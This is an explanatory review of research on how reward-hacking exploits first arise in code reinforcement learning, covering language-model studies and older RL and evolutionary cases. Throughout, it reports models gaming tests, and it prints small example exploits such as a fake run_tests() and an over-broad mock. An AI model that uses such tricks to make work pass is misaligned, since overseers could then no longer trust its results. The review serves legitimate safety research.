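# Where the first exploits in code reinforcement learning come from: pretraining priors or exploration

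## What does it mean for an exploit to come from a prior or from exploration?

Reward hacking occurs when a system under training raises its score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. For language models that write code, the score usually comes from running tests. A program can pass these without solving the problem by returning the expected answers from a lookup table, replacing the test function with an empty one, or ending the test process before any failure registers. Once an exploit raises the score, training makes it more common, but it is less clear how the exploit first appears. Researchers say it comes from a prior if the model already produces it occasionally when reinforcement learning begins, because of its earlier training data, and from exploration if it appears by chance among the many thousands of attempts sampled during reinforcement learning. The two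 overlap, and it is hard to state the choice between them in a way that an experiment can test.

### How training on tests works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Together, these distributions define a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt, which researchers call the policy. Developers pretrain the model on a large body of text and code, and may then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The starting model is the model just before reinforcement learning.

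Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. A prompt states a programming problem, and the policy generates several attempts at it, called rollouts. The training system runs the code in each rollout against test cases and computes a numerical reward from the results. An update changes the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely, and the next step samples from the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind on mathematics, code and logic problems. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced more than five million rollouts.

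Many experiments on reward hacking in code use an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. A rollout with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose that one rollout out of 16 passes the tests. The lone success then receives an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 pass, each success receives only +1. And if all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the group carries no learning signal, a case that *NGRPO* (2025) sets out to repair. Nothing in the formula depends on how a rollout earned its reward. A single exploit on a problem that no rollout solves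 honestly therefore gets a much stronger push than the same exploit among a crowd of correct answers.

### Where the tests and the task come apart

The reward that training measures, such as passing the given tests, is the proxy reward. What the designers want, such as a correct program, is the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The theorem covers policies that exist in principle, but whether a training run reaches a bad one depends on where it starts and what it samples.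 *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes the starting point in its definition by comparing the optimised policy with a base policy. For example, a traffic controller counts as reward hacking if it makes commutes worse than they are under typical human driving.

Identifying a first exploit requires a definition that applies to a single rollout. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a rollout as an exploit when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. In its environment, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the checking function, and it can rewrite either. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which is never used in training.

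A small invented example shows how little an exploit may require. The prompt asks for a function that returns the largest gap between neighbouring values in a sorted list, and mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer. The model responds:

```python
def largest_gap(nums):
    return 0

def run_tests():
    print("all tests passed")
```

Suppose the grading script defines its own `run_tests()`, loads the model's code, which also defines `run_tests()`, into the same program, and then calls the function. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one of the same name, so the script calls the model's version, no check fails, and a useless solution earns full marks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models in an environment with nearly this flaw, built on LeetCode programming problems. Their prompt mentions `run_tests()` but doesn't show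 its code.

Developers did not always expect models to exploit test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". At the time, developers worried about reward models, which are neural networks that grade answers. DeepSeek-AI kept these out of its reasoning training a month later because they are prone to reward hacking.

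### Prior and exploration

An exploit's prior is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. That probability depends on all of the model's earlier training. Besides human writing, many recent models have learned from other models' outputs, and many have already gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore uses two older small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both date from before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became standard, so any hacking should come from the experiment's own training. This choice removes that kind of reinforcement learning as a source of the prior, but human code and fine-tuning data can still contribute to it.

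Exploration means trying responses that the policy does not already favour. Some methods reward novelty, but in ordinary code training the only source of exploration is random sampling. The sampling temperature controls the amount of randomness. A temperature above 1 raises the chance of sampling unlikely tokens, and a temperature below 1 lowers it. DeepSeek-AI sampled at temperature 1 for most of its training and lowered it to 0.7 in a late stage, where higher values produced incoherent text. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Training tends to reduce it because each update concentrates probability on what has worked. Once entropy is near zero (entropy collapse), the rollouts for a prompt are nearly identical.

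### First exploit, reinforcement, onset

The phrase "the model learned to hack" covers three separate events. The first exploit is the first rollout that earns reward for an exploit. Reinforcement is the series of updates that make such rollouts more frequent. Onset is the step at which they reach a stated share of all rollouts, which Deng and colleagues set at one half. Onset is easy to see on a training curve, but the first exploit is only one of about 51,000 rollouts in a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

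Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows the gap between these events in a toy setting. The company trained a small Llama model to write short prose under formatting rules, with a hidden extra reward for using the word "silver". At first the word stayed so rare that it provided almost no learning signal. It then climbed to about half of the rollouts in roughly 20 steps, and later became dominant. Using a planted word is much simpler than getting round a test suite, but in code training too, rewarded exploits may already be occurring during a long flat stretch like this one, too rarely to be noticed.

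The model may also change internally during that stretch. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked how well models in code training could assess their own correctness, recognise the proxy and reason about exploits. These abilities emerged before sustained hacking and predicted when it would begin. The experiments used a fixed set of known loopholes in a single testing tool, so the order could differ with other loopholes or tools.

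The timing of onset is therefore poor evidence of where an exploit came from. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a starting model that hacked more often sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that hacked less, and the same starting model reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. Reinforcing a hack on one problem also spreads hacking to others. The researchers fitted a simulator to their runs to estimate which problems spread hacking the most. The top-ranked problem was about colouring a grid, and a sampled rollout for it returned the right numbers for three particular grid sizes and zero for everything else. The most common exploit at the start also may not be the one that becomes dominant. In a second environment, where a loophole rewarded programs for passing a few visible examples,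 plainly wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at the start and deliberate-looking hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate.

### Routes to a first exploit

The most ordinary source of an exploit is a habit copied from human code. Programmers write placeholder functions, special cases for known inputs, and mocks (stand-ins that let a test run without the real component). They also append small test functions to their own solutions. These habits are mostly harmless in a repository, but the same code earns reward in a training environment with a flaw that it exploits.

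A model can also inherit exploits from another model through distillation, which means fine-tuning it on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Developers commonly filter those outputs by running the tests, but this does not remove exploits, because an exploit passes the tests by definition. Khalifa and colleagues filtered solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini this way and found that about 1.2% of those that passed were hacks.

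A model may have read how a testing tool works, or how someone fooled it, without having seen an example of a solution that fools it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, simulated this kind of knowledge by training four open-weight models on synthetic documents about the testing environment. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using a prompt that did not mention hacking, and exploits emerged in all four.

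An exploit can also start as a plain error. A model misunderstands a problem and writes a wrong program, which passes because the tests are too weak to catch the error. This requires neither a habit of cheating nor knowledge of the grader. The update still reinforces the error, and if the reinforced behavior is general, such as returning a constant, the model can learn to use it as a method on other problems.

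Finally, exploits can carry over from other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on their arithmetic game, first with contaminated fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged as hacks rose from 4% to 41%. The exploit learned in the game was to override the checker, whereas the hacks on HumanEval copied the visible answers into the code. They did not train the model on HumanEval, so the result shows that earlier training can raise the hacking rate at which a new run would start, but not how the rate would change during that run.

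### Why the two answers overlap

Every rollout is a draw from the policy, and at the first step the policy is the starting model, so even a lucky mistake is one that this model already had some chance of making. The plain error therefore cannot be cleanly separated from the other routes by attributing it to exploration and them to the prior. Prime Intellect lists a non-zero starting probability among the conditions for hacking. Taken literally, this condition excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives some probability to every token. The sampler can exclude more. Deng and colleagues, for example, drew each token only from the most likely candidates, which together held 95% of the probability.

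The difference is one of degree. An exploit comes mainly from the prior if a modest number of ordinary samples from the starting model would contain it. It comes mainly from exploration if the starting model almost never produces it and the run finds it through a higher temperature, a novelty bonus or a large number of rollouts, each of which is another chance to find it.

Whether an exploit comes from the prior or from exploration depends partly on when it first appears. Shao and colleagues note that samples from the current policy and from the starting model differ little early in training and more later. An exploit in the first few steps is therefore close to a sample from the prior. One that first appears at step 150 comes from a policy that many updates have changed, and the starting model may have given it a far lower probability.

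### What an experiment can check

The obvious measurement is the starting rate, the share of the starting model's rollouts that contain a given exploit. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per problem before training in their `run_tests()` environment. Counting fails when an exploit is too rare to appear in the sample. For such cases, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that favours hacks and then corrects for the bias. This is difficult because a vast number of different texts amount to a hack. The rate also depends on what counts as an exploit. Deng and colleagues include correct programs that come with a weakened test function, since they take these to show intent, while Hu and colleagues require that the submission fail a strict check of the solution itself.

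The form of an exploit is also a clue to its origin. Hu and colleagues gave their models the same kind of training, but the models came to favor different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early with a success code, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file that reports failures as passes. Chance differences between runs might explain some of this, but the starting model is the most obvious explanation. The Qwen models also hard-coded test answers, which was not one of the three mechanisms under study, and they probably picked it up in a different way.

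Changing the prior and repeating the run gives better evidence. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. The hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout, whereas it had ended above 96% with the contaminated data. For that model and that loophole, hacking depended on the inherited examples. Such examples are not always necessary, since two of the eight models that skipped the fine-tuning and went straight into reinforcement learning also learned to hack. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, many variations of the reinforcement learning taught hacking very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked the model to look for hacks.

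The remaining test holds the starting model fixed and changes the sampling. Deng and colleagues found that raising the number of rollouts per problem from the default of 16 to as many as 64 can make onset earlier, which they attribute to better odds of sampling a rare exploit. This is plausible, but more rollouts also change the reinforcement, because a larger group is less likely to receive identical rewards, which would provide no training signal. Onset could therefore come earlier even if the first exploit appeared at the same step as before. Telling the two explanations apart requires finding the first rewarded exploit in each run, which should be possible with the rollout records that Deng and colleagues kept for their 325 runs.

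## How did exploits arise in reinforcement learning before language models?

Reward hacking is older than language models. Simulated boats, game characters and evolved programs earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended, without learning anything from human text. These cases show that exploration can find exploits with almost no prior knowledge. Random search can reach an exploit through a series of small changes if none of them lowers the score. If no such series exists, it has to find the whole exploit at once by chance.

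### Random actions

A reinforcement learning agent in a video game typically begins by pressing buttons more or less at random. Training then builds on whichever actions happened to earn points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the result in CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

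Clark and Amodei don't name the learning algorithm or say how many games the agent played, but the scoring shows how it could have reached the loop gradually. The agent earns points immediately when it hits a target, even by accident. It earns more by turning back to hit the target again, and better timing increases the number of hits per minute, so it never has to give up points to get closer to the loop. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a task easier to learn, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is optimal. That happened here, since the loop scored higher than any normal completion of the course, so more exploration would not have helped.

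A longer chain of steps takes many more trials to discover. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects. They learned by playing against each other, using Proximal Policy Optimization, the update rule from which GRPO descends.

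After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to jump in from ramps after about 100 million episodes, and the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area after about 110 million. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and "surf" on it to the shelter. The simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it carries the box with it. OpenAI's post on the work, *Emergent tool use*, states that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of the strategies.

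By then the seekers could already climb ramps and move boxes, which is most of what surfing requires, and they had a reason to look for a new way in because the hiders had blocked the old one. They still had to combine these skills in the right order, which earns a reward only once the seeker can see into the shelter. Baker and colleagues point out that in tool use only a very specific set of actions raises the reward, and the 270 million episodes between the ramp defence and surfing are consistent with that. At 240 timesteps per episode, the whole process took about 91 billion timesteps. The DeepSeek-R1 run had about five million rollouts, roughly one seventieth of the number of episodes in that process.

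Variety in the environment also mattered. All six stages of strategy and counter-strategy appeared with random team sizes, box shapes, starting positions and walls. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and stopped varying the rest, only two appeared. Random layouts presumably sometimes put the agents near a useful arrangement of objects, leaving a shorter sequence of actions to find by chance.

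### Mutation and selection

Evolutionary methods vary the network or program itself instead of its individual actions. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, applied a simple evolution strategy to eight Atari games. They started from a neural network with about 1.7 million random parameters. At each iteration they made 798 copies, added a little random noise to the parameters of each, and let every copy play one game. The noise from the 50 best copies then determined the next network:

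θ(t+1) = θ(t) + σ · Σ wᵢ εᵢ.

Here θ is the list of parameters, σ is the size of the mutations, εᵢ is the noise in the copy that ranked i-th, and wᵢ is a weight that falls with rank. With 50 parents, the best copy receives about 8% of the total weight. Only its rank counts, so it moves the network no further with a score of a million than with a narrow lead. Each of the three runs per game lasted 10 hours on 400 processors. A thousand iterations come to about 800,000 games, and the time limit allowed at most thousands of iterations.

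In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. In the first of two exploits, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, and the points from the kill were enough to earn an extra life, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. A single accidental jump at the right moment already raises the score, and selection can make such jumps more common. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end a game at the first death, because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives, and this choice also helped the exploit emerge. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give a different account in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, in which a known bug prevents the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both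 accounts, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve.

The second exploit used a bug that neither team could explain. After the agent completed the first level, the game did not advance to the next. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points by hopping around seemingly at random. Lehman and colleagues report that the bug appears only after the player solves the level in a specific sequence. Selection could lead to that sequence because clearing platforms earns points, which favours networks that can finish the level. Mutations then vary the route, and one route happens to trigger the bug.

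Finding that route still depended on luck. The best of the three runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Even the policy that could exploit the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

Evolution has also defeated software tests. GenProg is an automated repair system that mutates a faulty program and favours versions that pass more tests. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. A check of this kind might look like this in Python:

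```python
def in_order(out):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
```

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs to compare, so the function returns `True`. Lehman and colleagues do not report how many variants GenProg tried, but the exploit required few changes. The search started from a human-written program that already ran, and making it stop early can be enough for full marks. In another project, the score penalised processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

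In another case, the exploit arose in a single step. Researchers scored evolving programs by comparing their output with target files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every program in the group. Selection could not have favoured that program over the others, because they all benefited equally. A single accidental deletion was enough because the files stayed missing after the program finished. A training system can prevent this by restoring its files before every rollout.

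The same reliance on small gains keeps evolution from finding many better solutions. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs ended with an agent that dived to the bottom and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe this strategy is hard to escape because it is easy to reach and scores much more than random play.

### A whole exploit in one sample

Random exploration takes far longer to find an exploit when no intermediate rewards lead to it. Suppose an exploit needs ten correct actions in a row and each step offers four choices. If only the full sequence earns a reward, a random player finds it about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. If every correct step earns a reward and the player keeps what it has learned, it needs about four attempts per step, or 40 in total.

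Many exploits of a test suite are rewarded only when they are complete. Replacing `run_tests()`, for example, has no effect unless the name matches exactly. A program typing random sequences of 16 characters from the 95 printable ones would produce the line `def run_tests():` about once in 4 × 10³¹ attempts. A language model writes it easily because it has learned from a lot of code that contains test functions. It has also learned that a test harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the results, calls functions by name. It can therefore write the replacement, including a convincing success message, in one sample, relying almost entirely on its pretraining prior.

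Knowledge of this kind is a poor guide to flaws that no one has written about. Lehman and colleagues report that even the original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the blinking-platform bug after decades of play, so no text could have taught a model to look for it. They also describe how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on that chip's manufacturing quirks. The circuit was not an exploit, because it did the intended task, but a search that relied on textbooks would have been unlikely to find it.

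Blind search needs trials that take little compute and a score that rises with partial progress toward an exploit. A language model does not need the rising score because it can attempt the complete exploit directly, but its attempts cluster around methods that resemble its training data. It is therefore well suited to finding exploits that use ordinary programming conventions, such as exit codes and function names, but more likely to miss an undocumented quirk that appears only after many small adjustments.

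It is not always possible to tell from a finished exploit which kind of search produced it. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. A programmer who did this would be carrying out a deliberate attack, but the evolved network had no information about its opponents' memory. Its output encoding made very distant moves easy to produce, and selection favored them because they won games.

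### Search guided by a language model

Some systems combine the two kinds of search: a language model proposes programs, and an evolutionary procedure selects among them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Sakana AI. It produces GPU kernels, short programs that run on graphics processors, in Nvidia's CUDA framework. Language models translate operations from the machine-learning library PyTorch into CUDA. They then write new variants, and the system keeps good ones as material for the next round. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the models included DeepSeek-R1 and several of OpenAI's reasoning models. The search selects among kernels and does not change the models, so it is not reinforcement learning of a policy, but a flaw in the score has a similar effect.

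Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch versions. An outside user examined some of them and found that they were bogus. The company conceded, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". A memory flaw in the evaluation code had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check.

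A memory exploit can start as an ordinary bug. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for generated kernels, lists a common exploit that may be close to Sakana AI's. The kernel does nothing, but it passes because the evaluation code reads the output from a region of memory that still holds the right answer. Failing to write the output is an ordinary mistake, and a kernel that does no work is very fast, so a search for speed would pick it out of a large batch of honest attempts. The language model would only need to write code that compiles and occasionally make this kind of mistake.

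Other exploits on the lab's list depend much more on what the model knows. In one, the program calls ready-made library operators instead of computing the result in its own kernel. In another, it contains a real kernel but never runs it, and gets the answer from a simpler implementation. *Kevin* (2025), which used multi-turn reinforcement learning to train a model to write CUDA kernels, reported a similar shortcut in which the model copied the reference implementation. Random edits would rarely produce a correct library call or a working copy of the reference, but a model that has read PyTorch code can write either straight away. GPU kernel tasks therefore show both kinds of exploit under much the same score, those that can arise by accident and those that depend on knowledge.

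### Language models in the gridworlds

Knowledge can also narrow a search. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) places language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid environments that researchers designed in 2017 for older kinds of agent. In some of these, the agent receives a proxy reward, and a hidden score represents the true reward. The model sees the grid as text, reasons in writing, and chooses one of four moves. Its prompt does not mention goals or rewards.

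Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using groups of four episodes. In two of their four training environments, the reward is separate from the hidden score. In Boat Race, a small version of the CoastRunners problem, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalised for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present, but it should take the long way round in either case.

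In Boat Race, models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the reward rose to about +22, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the two smaller models took the shortcut, and their hidden scores stayed near zero. Two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and at 14 billion the figures were about 40 and 25. Larger models did better on both measures, but the gap between reward and hidden score was still about 15 points. The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments stopped before they fully converged because the computing budget ran out.

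Çağatan and Zhao explain the pattern as a lock-in to early success. Even a small language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds a modest but reliable strategy almost immediately. That strategy beats the more erratic episodes in its group, GRPO reinforces it, and the policy narrows before any episode contains a complete lap. Their figures for Boat Race support this explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training in these grids, completed laps and averaged a reward of 24. The loop that the smaller models learned earned no more reward than laps did, even by the flawed measure. The smaller models settled on the loop because they found it first, whereas the CoastRunners exploit was the best strategy available under the score.

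The lock-in was hard to prevent. One prompt told the model to value information, visit unexplored areas and accept moves that looked worse in the short term. The model explored more at first, but after it found the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, it settled on the same unsafe strategy, though later than before. Showing it ten past steps instead of two did not help, and neither did an update rule that gave credit to individual steps. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across more options, had no effect on the exploits at a coefficient of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that such a bonus varies single tokens, whereas a lap requires the agent to follow a different plan for many steps.

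Çağatan and Zhao also tested the four models before training. All four scored near the floor and showed none of the later gap between reward and hidden score, so they conclude that reinforcement learning produced the gap. That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't establish where the first exploit came from. Each baseline rests on 50 episodes, and a behaviour that occurs in 4% of episodes would be absent from a sample of that size about 13% of the time. A low average can also hide an occasional profitable step onto an arrow tile. And if initial competence causes the lock-in, the prior contributes a great deal, because it supplies the ability to read the grid and the tendency to head for the nearest reward, while sampling determines which tile the agent reaches.

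Language models can still learn a bad strategy by mistake. In a third environment, Island Navigation, models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Walking into the water ends the episode, which loses less reward than wandering for a long time with a penalty at every step, so training reinforced the mistake. One run at 14 billion parameters learned to reach the real goal, but the others did not reliably reach it. The reward and the intended score are the same in this environment, so walking into the water is not an exploit, but some exploits in code start the same way.

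These grids have no test files to overwrite, and Çağatan and Zhao name coding agents as an important next step. In code training, lock-in could favor either exploits or honest solutions. A policy that finds an easy exploit early may never learn to solve the problem. If honest solutions soon earn steady reward, the policy's outputs may narrow before it samples a rare exploit.

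## Which test-gaming habits could a model learn from human code?

Programmers regularly stop a test from failing without fixing the program, usually for a good reason. They skip a test while someone works on the bug, replace a payment service with a stand-in, or return a fixed value from a function they haven't written yet. Public repositories contain many examples of each, and a model pretrained on them could use any of these habits as an exploit during reinforcement learning. Software engineering researchers have counted several of these habits, mostly in Java projects. In the projects they studied, skipping a test was fairly common, but deleting one because it failed was very rare. The counts show what a model could have learned, but they are weak evidence about where a particular exploit came from.

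### Skipping a test

A Python developer can tell pytest, a widely used test runner, to leave out a test:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails since the parser change, issue 412")
def test_escaped_quotes():
    assert parse('"say ""hi"""') == ['say "hi"']
```

If the other tests pass, pytest reports success. A training environment that checks only for success would therefore reward a model for adding the first line to a test it could not pass.

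Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, searched about 122,000 commits (recorded code changes) in 15 large open-source Java systems. They found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a whole test class, spread across 949 commits (about 0.8% of the total). Developers marked the test with `@Ignore`, switched it off with a setting, removed the label that identifies it as a test, or commented it out. Of the 3,017 disabled tests the researchers followed, developers later re-enabled 30% and deleted 28%. The remaining 41% were still disabled at the end of the five-year study period.

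Kim and colleagues also read the history of about 340 disabled tests to find out why developers had disabled them. About 40% were disabled to hide a failure, usually while someone worked on the bug or because the test was flaky (it failed only some of the time). Another 23% were disabled because developers were adding or changing a feature and expected the test to fail in the meantime. The closest match to an exploit, disabling a test because the failure was too hard to fix, occurred in only seven cases. But developers often intended to return to a test and didn't. After fixing the bug, they re-enabled only 31% of the tests they had disabled because of a failure.

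*Studying Test Annotation Maintenance in the Wild* (Kim, Tsantalis and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader count of 23,936 changes to test annotations, the labels that control how a testing framework treats a piece of code, in 82,810 commits. That total includes moves from one framework to another, so it is a poor measure of how often developers skip tests. Opinions on skipped tests vary. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, offers an automatic check that flags them, and calls it a code smell (a sign of poor design) to leave a test disabled for a long time, especially without a stated reason. Peruma, Almalki and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Test Smells in Open Source Android Applications*, asked developers about smells in their own tests and got mixed answers about ignored tests.

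### Deleting a test or weakening its assertions

A developer can also keep the test but make it check less. An assertion is the line that compares the program's result with the expected one:

```python
assert total(cart) == 59.97         # before
assert total(cart) is not None      # after
```

The second version accepts any number. This can be reasonable if the exact price now depends on a changing tax rate, but in training it would let a wrong calculation pass.

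Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012), in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, compared successive versions of six Java programs and classified 17,427 changes to their tests. In 1,121 cases, a developer had repaired a test that would otherwise have failed on the new version. These repairs removed an assertion in 24% of cases, added one in 21%, and changed an expected value in 5%. Most repairs also changed how the test called the program, and only 10% changed nothing but assertions. This pattern fits developers adapting tests to a changed interface better than it fits developers lowering the standard. Pinto and colleagues also saw passing tests that developers had made less strict by removing assertions, but they give no count.

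Research papers also describe tools that repair tests automatically. One set of strategies replaces the expected value with the program's output, reverses a comparison, or wraps the failing call in code that catches the error. These repairs are sensible if the program is right and the test is out of date, but they hide the fault if the program is wrong, so this literature contains something close to a list of exploits.

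By contrast, a model that deletes a failing test is probably not copying a common human habit. *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha, 2025) covers 449,592 commits in seven Java projects and 24,431 deleted tests confirmed by hand. Only 0.47% of commits deleted a test. The paper examines the reasons in six of the projects, where 91.4% of the deleted tests covered code that developers had also deleted, and 7% still passed. Only 1.6% were failing tests, all of them placeholders in a single project. Pinto and colleagues had earlier counted 112 deleted tests that failed when run. They read 30 of these, and all 30 tested behaviour that the program no longer had. The two studies share six programs, so they aren't independent, and well-run projects may be unusually careful.

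Human code also includes tests that check nothing. Peruma and colleagues examined 656 Android apps and found at least one test smell in almost every app that had unit tests. The smells they counted include minor faults, such as unexplained numbers, but also tests with no assertion, tests whose body is commented out, and assertions that are always true, such as `assertEquals(true, true)`. JUnit, the standard Java testing framework, reports an empty test as a pass. Developers don't write all of these tests themselves. When Android Studio, the main tool for writing Android apps, creates a project, it adds an example test that checks whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and many developers leave it there. A model could learn from such files that a test need not examine the program, even if it never saw anyone try to deceive a reviewer.

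### Mocking the component under test

A test for a shop's checkout function shouldn't charge a real credit card. The developer can replace the payment step with a mock that returns a fixed answer. In the example below, the first test does this and the second replaces the checkout function itself:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_checkout():
    with patch("shop.charge", return_value="ok"):
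        assert shop.checkout(["tea"]) == "paid"

def test_checkout_mocked():
    with patch("shop.checkout", return_value="paid"):
        assert shop.checkout(["tea"]) == "paid"
```

The first test runs the real `checkout()` with a pretend payment. The second never runs it, so it passes even if the function is wrong. The two differ by only a couple of words, and a model that has seen thousands of tests like the first could easily write the second by mistake.

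*To Mock or Not To Mock?* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2017) studied how developers choose between creating a real dependency and simulating it with a mock. Databases and web services are typical candidates for mocking because they are slow or hard to set up. This use is legitimate, but a mock becomes an exploit when it replaces the part that the test should check, or when the program returns simulated results in place of real ones.

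Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often coding agents add mocks. Coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor use a language model to edit and run code with some independence. Hora and Robbes collected 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories that contained configuration files for at least one of these three tools. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one, and found 48,563 agent commits. They checked 500 of these by hand and found no mistakes. A test commit added or changed a test file. A mock commit was a test commit that also introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy", so the count covers every kind of stand-in.

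Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Mocks were added in 36% of the agents' 11,035 test commits and 26% of the other 158,326. Commits that added mocks made up about 8% of all agent commits and 3% of the rest, although the abstract loosely describes the 36% and 26% as shares of all commits. The mocking rate in test commits was similar across programming languages and across the three main agents, between 34% and 37%.

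The gap shrinks when agents and other authors work on the same project. Hora and Robbes compared them within 282 repositories that had between 10 and 49 agent commits. The median share of test commits with mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, and the effect size was almost zero. In 179 repositories with more agent activity, the medians were 36% and 28%, which the researchers class as a small effect. So part of the overall gap probably comes from which projects agents work on. For example, agents added mocks in 61 of their 87 test commits to Home Assistant, a popular home-automation project whose instructions for agents include mocking external services.

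Agents also seemed to use fewer kinds of stand-in. Among 496 repositories with at least one agent mock commit, agents' mock commits included names containing "fake" in 32% of repositories, compared with 57% for other authors' mock commits. The comparison is uneven because other authors made far more commits in most repositories and so had more chances to use each kind.

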